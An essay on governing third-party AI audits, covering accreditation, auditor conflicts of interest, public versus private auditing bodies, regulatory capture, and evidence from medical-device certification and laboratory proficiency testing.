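Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 American audit systems. All six in which the audited company chooses and pays a third-party auditor require accreditation, while the four with government inspectors don't. Accreditation thus seems to be the usual response to the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it doesn't remove that conflict. Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board modelled on the PCAOB. The board could set standards, discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. They also favour having a regulator or an accreditor choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

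Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors do worse work when they can sell their clients other services. Financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients who were willing to buy more from them later, and car emissions testers with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. The case for forcing companies to change auditors regularly is less clear. Auditors are more lenient with clients they know, but they also learn how a client's systems work, and rotation loses some of that expertise.

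Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a fixed standard is unlikely to be good enough a year after it is written. Their example is ChatGPT, which began handling images as well as text within a year, so an audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising how auditors work, examine how developers build models as well as the finished products, and push companies towards a safety culture like that of aviation or nuclear power.

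Governments could also do the hardest audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. American regulators take part in every step of checking an aircraft, but they only supervise the private firms that test radio devices. By this logic, government staff should test the most powerful models, especially when the tests need access to the models' internals, and private auditors should check companies' management and security under public supervision.

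Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their study describes who does what in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. It does suggest that officials who run audits themselves are better able to recognise good work by others. The drawback is that private auditors would get less practice on the most demanding tests.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through fees that companies opt into, and assign them to audits. This resembles the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose or pay them. The clearinghouse would give auditors a reason to become more skilled only if it identified the better ones and gave them more work.

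### Objections to accreditation and supervision

An accreditor that requires the methods it knows can keep auditing methods from changing, and auditors may then acquire less expertise, as in Gao and Zhang's model. Manheim and colleagues expect a permanent board to avoid this by revising its standards, but every revision takes time and consultation, and a test can go out of date within a few months. An accreditor could instead examine what auditors can find and let them choose how to find it. Such an exam is also hard to design, because evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend are "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

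Another danger is capture, in which the industry comes to control the body that is supposed to oversee it. California must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise on its criteria. Rivals may expose one another's self-serving arguments, but they all benefit from audits that are cheap and easy to pass. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility for this reason. A board of outsiders would be more independent, but it would have to draw on the same small pool of experts.

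Competition between accreditors can also lower standards. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that organisations selling credentials to AI auditors will be tempted to offer them faster and more cheaply. They want governments to set minimum training requirements. If clients value two badges equally, an auditor has an incentive to take the easier one, just as a company choosing its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

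The shortage of qualified people may be the most serious objection to requiring accreditation. Faveri and colleagues noted in 2024 that demand for AI auditors already far exceeded supply. An accreditor needs assessors who can at least recognise skilled auditing, and hiring them takes people away from auditing. A strict requirement introduced too early would either leave companies without auditors or force the accreditor to lower its pass mark.

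### What accreditation has done in other fields

In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality management for years. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each one. TÜV Rheinland had the required qualifications throughout, but a credential guarantees little when the audited company sets out to deceive. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

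The EU responded by supervising notified bodies more strictly. From 2013 it sent joint teams from several countries to assess them, and it recommended surprise visits to manufacturers. A new regulation then required every body to reapply. When it took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, down from more than 50 under the old rules. They couldn't handle all the work, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until as late as 2028 to switch to the new certificates.

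Average skill probably rose, if only because weaker bodies left. But the number of approvals withdrawn or refused measures the supervisor's strictness, not how many faulty devices the remaining bodies catch. The episode is better evidence that high minimum standards can create a backlog. An AI regulator that disqualified half of a few dozen auditors would face a similar backlog, and if the delay lasted several years, most of the systems waiting for an audit would be out of use before they were audited.

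Medical laboratories have their skill tested more directly. Since the early 1990s, American laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest tests have had to analyse samples whose contents the examiners know, typically five samples three times a year. A laboratory that repeatedly gets too many wrong can lose the right to offer that test. *Proficiency Testing Performance in US Laboratories* (Howerton, Krolak and colleagues, 2010) found that results improved between 1994 and 2006. Nearly every laboratory had to take part, so there was no untested group for comparison, and better equipment may explain some of the gain.

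Laboratories also try harder when they know they are being tested. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested patients' urine for drug treatment centres. The laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples that contained barbiturates. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the laboratories took more care with samples they recognised as tests. Raji and colleagues cite a similar finding from 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods.

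The threat of inspection can still improve ordinary work. Raji and colleagues describe a study in which financial auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whom it wasn't allowed to inspect. The two groups worked in different countries, so local law and business customs may account for part of the difference.

An AI accreditor could borrow the disguised-sample method by asking a developer to submit a model with a planted flaw for an ordinary audit and pay the auditor's usual fee. The auditor wouldn't know which audit was the test, so it would have to treat every audit as a possible test. This would work best for teams that test a model from outside, because a team with access to a company's internal records would soon find out where the model came from.
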